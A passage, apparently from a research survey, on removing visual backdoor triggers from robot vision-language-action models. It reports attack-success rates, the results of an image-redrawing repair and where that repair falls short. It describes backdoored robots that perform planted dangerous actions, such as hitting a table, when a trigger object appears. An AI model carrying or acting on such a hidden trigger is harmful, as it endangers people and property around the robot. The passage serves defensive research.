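Li and colleagues tested this on robots, using a checkerboard as the trigger and dangerous planted actions, such as hitting the table. With OpenVLA, attack success on four tasks fell from 90–97% to 3–7%, while ordinary success fell by one run in 30 on three tasks and stayed the same on the fourth. With another VLA, DexGraspVLA, the robot completed its intended task in 74% of triggered runs after the repair, compared with 87.5% of runs without the trigger or the repair. Each single-task figure comes from only 30 trials.

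Redrawing the suspicious part of the image worked better than blanking out its tokens. Li and colleagues scored each version by averaging its ordinary success rate with the share of triggered runs in which the attack failed. The full method, which redraws, scored 87.5%. The version with blanked-out tokens scored 68.3%, probably because blanking also removed information that the robot needed.

Image repair also has to be refitted if a new adapter changes the vision encoder, because the reference tokens come from that encoder. Taking those tokens from successful runs does not rule out a poisoned behavior that needs no trigger, since a robot that grips too hard can still succeed. Image repair also cannot remove a trigger word from the instruction.

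Bera was also less reliable when the trigger was a red bottle cap, which looked natural in the scene. A trigger is harder to handle if it is an object the robot needs for its task. Erasing a blue mug may stop the backdoor, but the robot then cannot fetch the mug. For triggers that cannot be separated from the task, Fu and colleagues recommend stopping the robot rather than attempting a repair.
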